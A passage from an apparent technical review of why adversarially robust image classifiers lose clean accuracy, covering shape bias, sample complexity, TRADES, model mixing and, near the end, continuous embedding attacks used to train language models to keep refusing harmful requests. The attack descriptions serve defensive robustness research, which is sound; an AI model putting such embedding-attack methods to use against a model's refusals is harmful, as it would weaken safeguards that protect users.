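These results are consistent with the transfer results of Salman and colleagues. In the transfer tests, the new training and test images came from the same distribution, so a background that helped in training would help equally in testing. In Waterbirds, the background matched the bird in 95% of the training images but only half the test images. The budgets differed too. On most datasets the best transfer came from very small budgets, while reliance on backgrounds grew as the budget increased.

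### Shape and texture

Researchers have also looked at whether a network recognises an object by its shape or its texture. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* tested this in 2020 with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. If a network answers "cat", it has used the shape, and if it answers "elephant", the texture. The paper compared three standard convolutional networks with versions trained against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 3. Counting only pictures for which a network named either the object that matched the shape or the one that matched the texture, the standard networks chose the shape 25% of the time on average and the robust ones 67%.

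The study also removed texture or shape from ordinary images. It used only images that both the standard and robust versions of a network had classified correctly, so both start at 100% accuracy. Each pair of figures gives the standard network's accuracy, then the robust network's.

| Change to the image | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette only | 7.7% → 9.3% | 10.2% → 24.1% | 4.0% → 22.3% |
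| Pure black and white | 20.1% → 35.3% | 43.5% → 44.6% | 17.0% → 53.9% |
| Texture replaced | 6.3% → 9.1% | 13.7% → 12.5% | 10.7% → 15.6% |
| Pieces scrambled | 34.6% → 16.9% | 49.7% → 31.2% | 58.0% → 34.5% |
| Common corruptions | 35.1% → 44.9% | 58.3% → 38.8% | 56.9% → 48.8% |

Robust networks usually did better when texture was missing and always did worse when scrambling destroyed the shape. On common corruptions such as noise and blur, only AlexNet improved. Relying more on shape therefore helped with only some new kinds of image, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 17 to 26 points.

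The preference for shape may be less certain than the 67% suggests. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the mixed pictures on several grounds:

- Many of them are hard to recognise. When people tried to identify the texture, they agreed with one another much less often than on clearer pictures.
- The score is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A higher score can therefore mean that a network has become worse at textures and no better at shapes.
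- The test considers only a few of the possible answers. If a network's first choice is "rabbit", which is not on the list, and its second is "cat", the test records "cat".

They built a new benchmark of 6,000 pictures that show either a clear shape or a clear texture. A network must choose among all its usual classes, and it scores 1 if it ranks the right one first, ½ if it ranks it second, and so on. The new benchmark consistently detected the effects of training methods designed to make networks focus on shape, while the mixed pictures did so only partly.

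The ratio problem does not affect the 2020 silhouette results, because they measure accuracy directly. ResNet-50 did become better at recognising silhouettes, but its accuracy was still only 22% on images that it had originally classified perfectly, which is far from relying on shape as people do.

The older study also covered only convolutional networks. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification and Segmentation* (2025) separates shape and texture differently and finds that convolutional networks still favour texture, while vision transformers are almost balanced between the two. Adversarial training therefore has less texture preference to remove in a transformer, and the shift toward shape reported in 2020 may not carry over to the transformers that now lead on robustness.

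### Simplicity in CLIP models

Adversarial training should help under distribution shift if robust features are simpler and simpler predictors generalise better to new data. But a study of more recent models suggests that simplicity and robustness don't always occur together.

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) made CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, favour simpler functions without adversarial training. In the ResNet versions, they smoothed the sharp corner in the activation function by setting a parameter, β, below 1, the value that gives the usual function. In the transformer version, they rescaled the weights of the normalisation layers.

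To measure simplicity, they gradually blended one image into another, altering only the broad, slowly varying patterns or only the fine detail, and recorded how much the model's output changed. They divided the sensitivity to broad patterns by the sensitivity to fine detail, so a higher ratio means a simpler model. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.2 is another later test set with a slight distribution shift.

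| β | Simplicity ratio | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR-10 under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 96.0% | 90.2% | 86.0% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 96.2% | 90.9% | 86.0% | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 96.4% | 91.4% | 87.7% | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 87.2% | 26.6% |

Simpler models did slightly better on clean images, better on shifted ones and much worse under attack. The transformer's accuracy under PGD attack likewise fell from 32.5% at its most complex setting to 17.3% at its simplest. Chang and colleagues relate this to Mądry and colleagues' expectation that a robust decision boundary has to be more complicated.

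The benefit under distribution shift was less consistent on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs. Making the ResNet-101 slightly simpler raised its score on shifted data from 27.5 to 30.9, but making it even simpler lowered the score to 27.8.

The attack results also need caution, because a robust accuracy of 41% suggests that the attack was weak. None of these models was adversarially trained, and a strong attack with a similar budget usually reduces the accuracy of such networks to about zero. Smoother activation functions can also make gradients easier for an attack to follow, so part of the drop may come from a more effective attack rather than a more fragile model.

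We therefore can't tell from the study whether adversarial training makes a model simpler. But it is evidence against treating "simple", "robust" and "general" as the same property. Its simpler models were less sensitive to fine detail, like the early filters of robust networks in the 2020 study, yet these models were easier to attack.

### When "less general" is the right description

The evidence supports calling the kept features less general, as a group, for new images from the training distribution. Fragile features alone can produce a useful classifier, and in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, the adversarially trained network was 4.4 percentage points less accurate than the standard one. Calling the kept features less general is wrong, or at least misleading, for new tasks with their own training data, because a robust network's features often work as well as a standard network's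 or better.

Which features generalize further under distribution shift depends on what changes. A network that has kept outlines can cope better when texture disappears, but one that has kept backgrounds does worse when objects appear in new places. Both outlines and backgrounds can remain predictive under a small attack, and the adversarial loss does not favor outlines, even though only they belong to the object.

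## Can more data or a different training method recover the lost accuracy?

In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, no amount of data can recover the lost accuracy. But on photographs, trying more examples or a better training method also tests whether the features alone explain the loss. If the loss shrinks, the features alone can't have made it unavoidable.

### A staircase and a straight line

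Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a problem in which one predictor is both accurate and robust, but adversarial training misses it when data are scarce. Each input is a single number x. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and a small share δ of them lie a distance ε to one side. The task is to predict

$$y=m\cdot\mathrm{round}(x)+\text{noise}$$

with m = 1. The attacker can move a whole number by ε in either direction, which never changes the result of rounding. A staircase with a level step around each whole number is therefore right on every input, with or without an attack. The straight line y = x is slightly wrong beside each step. At 3.1, for example, it gives 3.1 instead of 3. Few inputs lie there, so on clean data the line is almost as good as the staircase.

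Both kinds of training choose from the same family of smooth curves and pay a penalty for bending. A straight line has no bends, so standard training on a small sample chooses something close to a line. Adversarial training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\tilde x\in B(x_i)}\big(f(\tilde x)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2$$

where B(x) contains the whole number nearest to x and the two points beside it, and the last term is the penalty for bending. The maximum forces the curve to be level around every training point, so it has to form steps.

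The steps lead to errors where the training set has no examples. Raghunathan and colleagues made five steps common and each of the others 20 times rarer. If there are ten steps in all, a sample of 40 misses any given rare step about two times in three. If it misses all five, a line through the points from 0 to 4 still gives the right answers from 5 to 9. But if a curve has levelled off around 4, nothing in the data makes it rise again. If it stays at 4, its errors on the rare steps add about 0.52 to the mean squared error. The line's errors beside the steps add 0.0001 if ε is 0.1 and δ is 1%.

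In a sample of 25,000, each rare step appears about 240 times, so the robust curve has data for every step and comes close to the best predictor. It also becomes more accurate than the standard curve, because it predicts correctly next to a step even when the sample contains no examples there.

The problem is convex, so poor optimisation cannot explain the lost accuracy. Both kinds of training reach the same predictor given infinite data, so a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the distribution cannot explain it either. The remaining explanation is that the robust curve is more complicated and so takes more examples to learn. Raghunathan and colleagues saw the same effect when they added random alterations to the training set instead of worst-case ones.

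### A flat staircase

Setting m to 0 makes all the steps the same height, so the best predictor is a flat line. In this case, adversarial training gives lower error on clean data than standard training. Standard training on a few noisy points tends to fit a line with the wrong slope. Adversarial training requires the same prediction at x − ε, x and x + ε, which penalises any slope and cancels some of the noise. Without noise, adversarial training has no advantage, because both methods produce the flat line from a single example.

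In this family of problems, adversarial training hurts when the robust predictor is more complicated than the standard one and helps when it is equally simple. This fits poorly with the claim that networks lose accuracy because their robust predictor is simpler. A simpler predictor should need fewer examples, so a shortage of data would not explain its errors well.

### Labels from a standard model

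Collecting more labelled data is expensive, but in the staircase problem the new examples don't need labels from people. A standard model already predicts well on whole numbers, including steps it has never seen. Robust self-training uses it as follows:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to predict labels for a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Add these inputs and their predicted labels to the training set.
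4. Run adversarial training on the combined set.

With 1,000 extra unlabelled inputs, this nearly eliminated the trade-off in the staircase problem. The resulting curve was robust and about as accurate on clean data as the standard one.

Raghunathan and colleagues compared this with results on CIFAR-10, where the self-training figures come from an experiment by Carmon and colleagues.

| CIFAR-10 | Standard training | Adversarial training | Robust self-training |
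|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, training images | 100% | 100% | not given |
| Clean accuracy, test images | 95.2% | 87.3% | 89.7% |
| Robust accuracy, test images | 3.5% | 45.8% | 62.5% |

The adversarially trained network also classified 100% of the training images correctly under attack. Raghunathan and colleagues conclude that the network is expressive enough and loses accuracy because it fails to generalise. But a network can reach that score by memorising the training images, so this one may still be too small to represent a predictor that is robust on new images.

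Self-training recovered 2.4 of the 7.9 points of lost clean accuracy, or about 30%. Some of that gain may come from the training method, because Carmon and colleagues used a version of TRADES instead of plain adversarial training. But robust accuracy also rose by almost 17 points. If the network had only moved along a fixed trade-off, one of the two accuracies should have fallen.

A follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), makes more use of the standard model in the loss. For each unlabelled image, one term pulls the new network's prediction on the clean image towards the standard model's prediction, and another does the same for its prediction under attack. This resembles distillation from a teacher trained on clean data, except that the teacher also labels images that neither network has seen.

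### Smaller training sets

If a shortage of data causes the loss, training on less data should make it worse. Raghunathan and colleagues trained WideResNet-40-2 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 ranging from 1,250 images to the full 50,000, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. The gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training narrowed as the training set grew. They extrapolate that enough data would close the gap.

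The trend is evidence against the idea that relying on robust features lowers accuracy no matter how much training data there is. Extrapolating the gap to zero is less certain, because it could shrink steadily and still level off before then. The perturbation budgets were also at most half the usual 8/255, and features that are robust at a small budget could stop being robust at a larger one.

Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With few examples, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added data, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. They suggest that a small sample isn't enough to learn a good standard classifier, so training the model to ignore small changes to the input helps. With more data, the standard classifier can learn from weak patterns that the robust one has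 to ignore.

The two sets of CIFAR-10 results may come from different parts of the same curve of accuracy gap against training set size. Raghunathan and colleagues mention that with only about 100 training images, the robust network can be slightly more accurate than the standard one. As the training set grows, the robust network could therefore start ahead, fall behind, and then narrow the gap. The experiments used different networks and budgets, so this is only one possible way to reconcile the results.

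On MNIST, with the full training set and a budget of 0.3, Tsipras and colleagues got 99.3% clean accuracy from standard training and 97.4% from adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues, however, found no such loss. Their adversarially trained network was more accurate than the standard one on small samples, and both ended up with the same small error.

They attribute the difference to the initial weights. With the initialisation that Tsipras and colleagues used, adversarial training still hadn't converged after many passes through the data. With Xavier initialisation, which scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, it converged faster and reached the same robustness without a drop in clean accuracy. Standard training worked equally well with either initialisation.

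A result from Tsipras and colleagues supports this explanation. When they made half of each batch clean, clean accuracy at the same budget rose to 99.2%, while robust accuracy fell only from 89.9% to 89.5%. A network that had to give up fragile features to be robust could not have regained nearly all of its clean accuracy while losing so little robustness. On CIFAR-10, however, the same change recovered only part of the lost accuracy and made the network noticeably less robust.

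### Robustness takes more examples than accuracy

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In their main model, each of the d input values is normally distributed around +1 or −1, with a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4). The learner has to work out which sign goes with which label for each value, since this differs from one value to the next.

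A single example is enough for high clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Suppose d = 10,000 and σ = 5. Each weight is +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. On a new input, the 10,000 small signals add up to a margin of about 10,000, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

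An ℓ∞ attacker subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the classifier's margin. When the learner uses one example, noise raises the average absolute weight to about 4.1, so an attack with ε = 0.5 subtracts about 20,000 from a margin of 10,000, and robust accuracy is practically zero. Averaging 25 examples shrinks the noise in each weight from 5 to 1 and lowers the average absolute weight to about 1.2. The same attack then subtracts only about 5,800, so the classifier is right almost every time, even under attack.

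In general, the learner has to average until εσ/√n is below about 1. Since σ is of order d^(1/4), this requires

$$n\approx c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

for some constant c. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error is close to one half.

Noise in the weights makes this classifier fragile, and more data removes that noise without removing any predictive feature. But the classifier doesn't lose clean accuracy, so the theorem explains why robust accuracy is hard to achieve, not why clean accuracy falls. Much of the paper's evidence from real images has the same limitation. Its CIFAR-10 network, for example, showed robust overfitting but still classified about 87% of clean test images correctly. On SVHN, standard accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did.

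The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on what the classifier can compute. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which, as in Nakkiran's first problem, every input value is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that rounds the values first needs no more than it does for clean accuracy. Adding a similar threshold to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a classifier lacks data or suitable functions, since fixing either one improves robustness.

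### When more data makes a model drop a feature

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2021), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, showed that more data can also make an adversarially trained model worse on clean inputs. They studied a linear model with normally distributed features and a loss equal to minus the margin. Each weight has a maximum size, and training sets each weight separately, using the training-set average of the feature multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). A feature gets the largest positive weight if this average is above ε, the largest negative weight if it is below −ε, and a weight of zero if it is in between.

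Suppose a feature has a true signal of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows how often training gives it the correct, positive weight.

| Training examples | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 42% |
| 16 | 84% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 16% |
| 400 | nearly 100% | 2% |

More data helps the model recognise a usable feature when the perturbation budget is 0.5. At a budget of 1.2 the feature is not usable, but in a small sample it can look stronger than it is. More data corrects that mistake, so the model drops the feature more reliably and its predictions on clean inputs get worse.

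Min and colleagues also claim a middle regime for budgets slightly below the signal, in which the error falls, rises and then falls again as data are added. This cannot happen in the model they define, because whenever the budget is below the signal, each extra example makes the correct weight more likely and the wrong one less likely. They did see the error rise and then fall in a separate simulation that counted misclassifications, so the pattern may occur under other losses.

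In another of their constructions, points from the two classes face each other at a distance of 2μ. If the budget is larger than 2μ, the model can protect a training point only by moving the boundary past the opposite point, which it then misclassifies. Each new training point can add another mistake. Real image budgets are usually much smaller than the distance between classes, and Min and colleagues say that the attack rarely exceeds the signal in practice. Their results still help interpret the sample-size test, because if more data reduces the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, the budget can't have ruled out all the features that the network is missing.

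### When robust accuracy falls too

When training data is scarce, adversarial training can even lower robust accuracy. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse and colleagues, 2022) studies this effect for attacks that directly target the information that identifies the class, such as a patch covering part of an object.

Suppose a linear classifier is trained on 50 examples with 1,000 input values each. One value carries the whole signal, with strength 6, and the rest are random noise. With so few examples, the classifier can also separate the training set using noise alone, with a margin of about √(1,000/50) ≈ 4.5. Under standard training, the classifier relies mostly on the signal because 6 is larger than 4.5. Under adversarial training, the attacker can reduce the signal by 5, which leaves a strength of only 1, so the classifier relies mostly on the noise, which is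 useless on new examples.

The paper's theorem implies approximately these accuracies:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | nearly 100% | 91% |
| Adversarial, budget 5 | 91% | 59% |

The adversarially trained classifier no longer uses the feature that is both more predictive and more robust, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the feature argument. The attack only made that feature look weak compared with accidental patterns.

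Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training against black masks of two by two pixels lowered robust accuracy when the training set was small and raised it when the set was large. On small sets of land and water bird images, training against motion blur or changes in lighting also lowered robust accuracy. These attacks differ from the usual ℓ∞ attack, so the results may not apply to it, but they show that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy without improving robustness.

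### TRADES and its weight

Other remedies keep the data and change the training method. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly until an attacker alters them. For example, a network with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy has a robust error of 54.2%, which is the sum of 12.7% clean error and 41.5% boundary error.

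Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, writes the loss in a form equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\delta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The second term penalises any change in the predicted probabilities under attack, whether or not the prediction is right. Its usual weight on CIFAR-10 is β = 6.

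If plain adversarial training lost accuracy mainly because it never uses clean images, adding a loss term for clean images should help. Wang and colleagues compared plain adversarial training with TRADES, which includes such a term, on CIFAR-10, averaging three runs. With a ResNet-18, TRADES had 79.7% clean accuracy and 47.6% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for plain adversarial training. TRADES was also less accurate on clean images and slightly more robust with a WideResNet-28-10.

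Lowering the weight doesn't solve the problem either. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks with two values of the weight and measured their robust accuracy using 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, weight 2.0 | 81.9% | 41.5% |
| TRADES, weight 0.2 | 91.5% | 3.3% |
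| Plain, training budget 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% |
| Plain, training budget 4/255 | 88.5% | 36.6% |
| Plain, training budget 1/255 | 93.1% | 20.5% |

In this comparison, reducing the training budget gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness than changing the TRADES weight. TRADES can adjust the balance between the two, but most of the drop in clean accuracy remains. The lack of a clean-data term in the training objective is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

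### Separate settings for clean and attacked images

Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations by their mean and variance. Attacked images produce different means and variances from clean ones, so a shared set of statistics may suit neither. AdvProp (Xie et al., 2020) keeps separate statistics for clean and attacked images but uses the same network weights for both otherwise. At test time it uses only the clean statistics.

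AdvProp uses attacked images to improve accuracy on clean ones. Min and colleagues cite it as a sign that such images can help if training uses them in the right way. The loss of accuracy in adversarial training seems to come at least partly from using one set of internal statistics for both clean and attacked images. But AdvProp's clean setting is not designed to withstand attacks, so its success doesn't show that one predictor can be both accurate and robust.

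Hou and Liu extended this idea to a whole range of budgets. Their Threat Conditional Network takes the expected budget ε as an extra input and uses it to adjust the activations F(x) of each layer:

$$(1+\Gamma(\epsilon))\odot F(x)+B(\epsilon)$$

Γ rescales each channel and B shifts it. Together they add 4.6% more parameters, and all settings share the other parameters. During training, the attack uses budgets between 0 and 8/255, with extra weight on clean images.

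| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Plain adversarial training | 84.1% | 43.1% |
| Conditional network, set to 0 | 93.9% | 11.7% |
| Conditional network, set to 8/255 | 87.4% | 45.2% |

At its clean setting, the network recovers almost all of the lost accuracy. Its shared layers must therefore hold most of the information that a standard network uses, and small adjustments control how much of it reaches the prediction. The values of Γ that Hou and Liu list for each layer differ by less than 0.04 between the two settings. The network seems to suppress features rather than fail to learn them. However, it also trains on clean images, so ordinary adversarial training might not preserve the same information.

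The last row is a fairer test of the trade-off because the setting stays fixed whether or not there is an attack. With that setting, the network recovers 3.4 of the 11.0 lost points and is also slightly more robust. It reaches 93.9% only if someone sets it for clean data, and whoever runs a real system may not know whether an attack is coming.

The method also worked less well on Tiny-ImageNet. With a WideResNet-28-10, the conditional network had 68.5% clean accuracy at its clean setting, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 21.8%, compared with 39.6% after plain adversarial training. Sharing layers between settings evidently reduces robust accuracy on a harder task.

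### Mixing two networks

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, avoided the need for a signal from outside by combining a standard network with a robust one. The mixed prediction is

$$p_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}+\alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}$$

with α at least ½. The method relies on a difference in confidence. Robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even if the right answers are on attacked images and the wrong ones on clean images.

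Suppose the robust network's weight, α, is 0.6 and the standard network always gives its chosen class a probability of 1. On a clean picture of a cat, the robust network wrongly gives dog the higher probability, 0.45 against 0.40 for cat, while the standard network chooses cat. The mixture gives cat 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 and dog 0.27, so it classifies the picture correctly. On an attacked picture of a dog, the standard network chooses cat, but the robust network gives dog 0.90 and cat 0.05. The mixture gives dog 0.54 and cat 0.43, so it is correct again.

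In general, the standard network can't overturn the robust network's prediction if the robust network's first choice leads its second by more than (1 − α)/α. Bai and colleagues therefore transform the robust network's outputs to make confident predictions more confident and uncertain ones more uncertain. They choose the transformation's three parameters by a quick search, without retraining either network.

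On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best robust network at the time, and its robust accuracy was only 0.87 points lower. Bai and colleagues tested the mixture with AutoAttack and with attacks designed for it.

The split between clean and boundary error helps explain why the loss of robust accuracy is small. An image that the robust network misclassifies without an attack already counts as a failure under attack, so using fragile features to classify such images can raise clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy. The robust network had stopped using those features on all images, including those where ignoring them did not improve robustness.

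Such a mixture would not recover the lost accuracy on the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, because a clean input there looks exactly like an attacked one when the strong feature and the faint ones disagree. On photographs, the robust network's confidence helps distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones. The mixture's success is therefore evidence that much of the loss on CIFAR-100 is avoidable, but also that the standard network has useful information that the robust one lacks or ignores.

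### The training methods of 2026

The most direct attempts to improve adversarial training itself have made modest progress. Wang and colleagues found that full-strength attacks on images near the decision boundary reduce accuracy without adding robustness, so they use weaker attacks on those images. They also add a consistency term, for which they attack two altered versions of an image and blend the results. The model's prediction for this blend must match a blend of its predictions for the two versions before the attack.

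With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and robust accuracy against AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%. They then added their method to a stronger existing one and compared it with 11 others, using a PreActResNet-18:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | CIFAR-100, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| MMA (2020) | 85.5% / 37.2% | 60.6% / 18.4% |
| ReBAT (2023) | 82.1% / 50.7% | 56.1% / 27.6% |
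| RPAT (2025) | 82.3% / 50.8% | 56.4% / 27.6% |
| Robust Alignment (2026) | 82.8% / 51.7% | 56.9% / 28.1% |

Both figures improved over the previous best method, so needless complexity near the decision boundary probably causes some of the loss. But clean accuracy rose by only about half a point, and a standard ResNet-18 is still more than ten points ahead on CIFAR-10. Either this complexity causes only a small part of the loss, or the method removes little of the complexity.

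Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, tried to preserve what a network has already learned. They started with a vision transformer that had 96.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They used a short trial of adversarial training to find the 5% of weights in its main layers with the largest gradients, then trained only those weights.

| Weights that training changes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
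|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| All | 85.0% | 41.2% |
| Selected 5% | 82.6% | 41.6% |
| Selected 1% | 81.5% | 40.8% |

Freezing most of the weights during adversarial training lowered clean accuracy slightly more than training all of them, so the loss probably doesn't come from overwriting useful weights throughout the network. The change that makes the network robust is concentrated in a few weights, and that same change causes most of the accuracy loss. Wang, Ding and Wang acknowledge that the trade-off "is not eliminated". Using TRADES as the loss function raised clean accuracy to 87.0% when only the selected 5% of weights were trained, and to 86.2% when all of them were.

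None of these methods gets a single fixed classifier above 88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 while keeping it robust at 8/255. Networks trained on tens of millions of synthetic images, such as the transformer of Wu and colleagues, do much better on both measures. Those networks are often larger and train for longer, so the extra images don't account for all of the improvement. Still, the improvement is many times larger than any that the new loss functions have achieved on the original 50,000 images, so a shortage of data is more likely than a flaw in the loss function to have caused much of the lost accuracy.

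## Does the same trade appear in language models?

An attacker can change an image by making a pixel slightly brighter, but can only change text by replacing or adding words, which may change the meaning of a sentence and therefore the right answer. Finding the worst set of replacements is also slow, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

Language models turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, so researchers usually attack these numbers during training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker shift every embedding in a prompt by up to ε, using gradient steps much like those of PGD. One attack took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for the text attack in an earlier method, R2D2. Models trained this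 way became more resistant to attacks made of real text. A related method, latent adversarial training, shifts the activations of later layers instead.

A shifted embedding usually matches no word, which in principle makes the attack easy to undo. Two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. An attacker who can shift each embedding by up to 0.1 can move two embeddings to the same point only if they start at most 0.2 apart, which requires a similarity of at least 0.98. For words less similar than this, a model could replace each shifted embedding with the nearest real one and recover the text exactly, as rounding does in Nakkiran's first problem. A small embedding attack therefore doesn't force a model to do worse on ordinary text, although a trained model may still do worse if it never learns anything like rounding.

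### GPT-2 before and after

Elimadi tested this on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. Seven copies started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. One copy had standard training. The other six minimised

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

where L_adv is the next-word loss after ten steps of PGD on the embeddings. The weight α was 0.2 or 0.5, and the budget was 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length.

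Elimadi then tested the models on two tasks. The first was to identify an indirect object. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". A model passes if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The second task was to compare years. After "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", the next two digits should be above 32. The score is the probability the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the rest.

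| Budget | α | Loss added by an attack | Indirect object, accuracy | Year comparison, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.642 | 99.6% | 0.671 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.655 | 99.4% | 0.609 |
| 7.5% | 0.2 | 0.556 | 99.4% | 0.584 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.495 | 99.5% | 0.554 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.494 | 99.5% | 0.559 |
| 7.5% | 0.5 | 0.413 | 99.4% | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.362 | 99.4% | 0.442 |

Adversarial training barely reduced performance on the first task but reduced it much more on the second. The original checkpoint scored 0.706 on year comparison, so the extra standard training accounts for only a small part of the decline.

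Accuracy on the first task doesn't change if the model gives the right name a lower probability but still picks it, whereas the year score depends on the probabilities themselves. A model that gives later years a total probability of 80% and earlier ones 13% scores 0.67. One that gives them 60% and 16%, with the rest on other words, scores 0.44 but still gives the right years more probability than the wrong ones. Part of the decline in the year score could therefore come from lower confidence.

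The closest equivalent of clean accuracy for a language model is its next-word loss on ordinary text. Elimadi reports how much an attack adds to that loss but not the loss without an attack, so the effect of robustness on the model's performance at its main task is unknown.

### Fewer features, and sometimes a smaller circuit

Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on one layer each of the standard model and the most robust one. On the indirect-object prompts, 1,612 features were active at the relevant words in the standard model and 1,196 in the robust one, a drop of 26%. On year comparison the count fell by 36%, from 563 to 360, but the robust model was also worse at that task, so it may have used fewer features because it was doing less of the task.

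The 26% drop is easier to interpret because accuracy hardly changed. The robust model may activate fewer features on each of these prompts, or different prompts may share more of the same features. The drop doesn't mean that the robust model has fewer features overall. Both SAEs had dictionaries of 12,288 features, nearly all in use, and both averaged 32 active features per token.

SAE reconstruction error was also 2.65% lower for the robust model. Across the six adversarially trained models, though, the error wasn't closely related to robustness. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 made the model more robust at every budget but slightly raised the error.

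To measure circuits, Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections between the model's components by importance for the indirect-object task. The test keeps only the top connections and gives the others the values they would have if the names in the prompt were swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the original score that the model retains.

| Faithfulness required | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
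| Standard model, connections | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust model, connections | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The robust circuit is smaller only when the required faithfulness is 90% or more, and the size of that advantage is uncertain. The robust model's circuit reaches 97% faithfulness with 2,000 connections, falls to 92% with 4,000, and is above 95% again with 8,000. If we required the circuit to stay above 95% as it grows, the advantage would shrink from a factor of eight to two. According to the abstract, the advantage holds for every robust model that passed the entry tests, but according to the results section, Elimadi computed the 90% and 95% figures only for the main pair.

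These results fit the switch in one respect, since a more robust model did similar work with fewer active features. But Elimadi didn't match features between the two SAEs or test which ones an attack could exploit, so the missing features may not have been fragile. The study also doesn't connect the missing features to the lower year score. If the rounding argument holds for GPT-2's vocabulary, that decline was also avoidable.

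### What chat models lose

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and adversarial training usually aims to make the models refuse even when people write prompts to get around the refusal. CAT, a method from Xhonneux and colleagues, pairs each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful response, then perturbs the embeddings to make the harmful response more likely. One part of the loss raises the probability of the refusal under this attack, another lowers the probability of the harmful response, and a third trains the model to answer ordinary, unaltered requests.

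Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, applied continuous adversarial training (CAT) to six chat models. They measured how often a judge model preferred each model's answers to those of an older model, Davinci-003, after correcting for answer length. A rate of 50% means the judge preferred neither model overall.

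| Model | Before | After CAT | After ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
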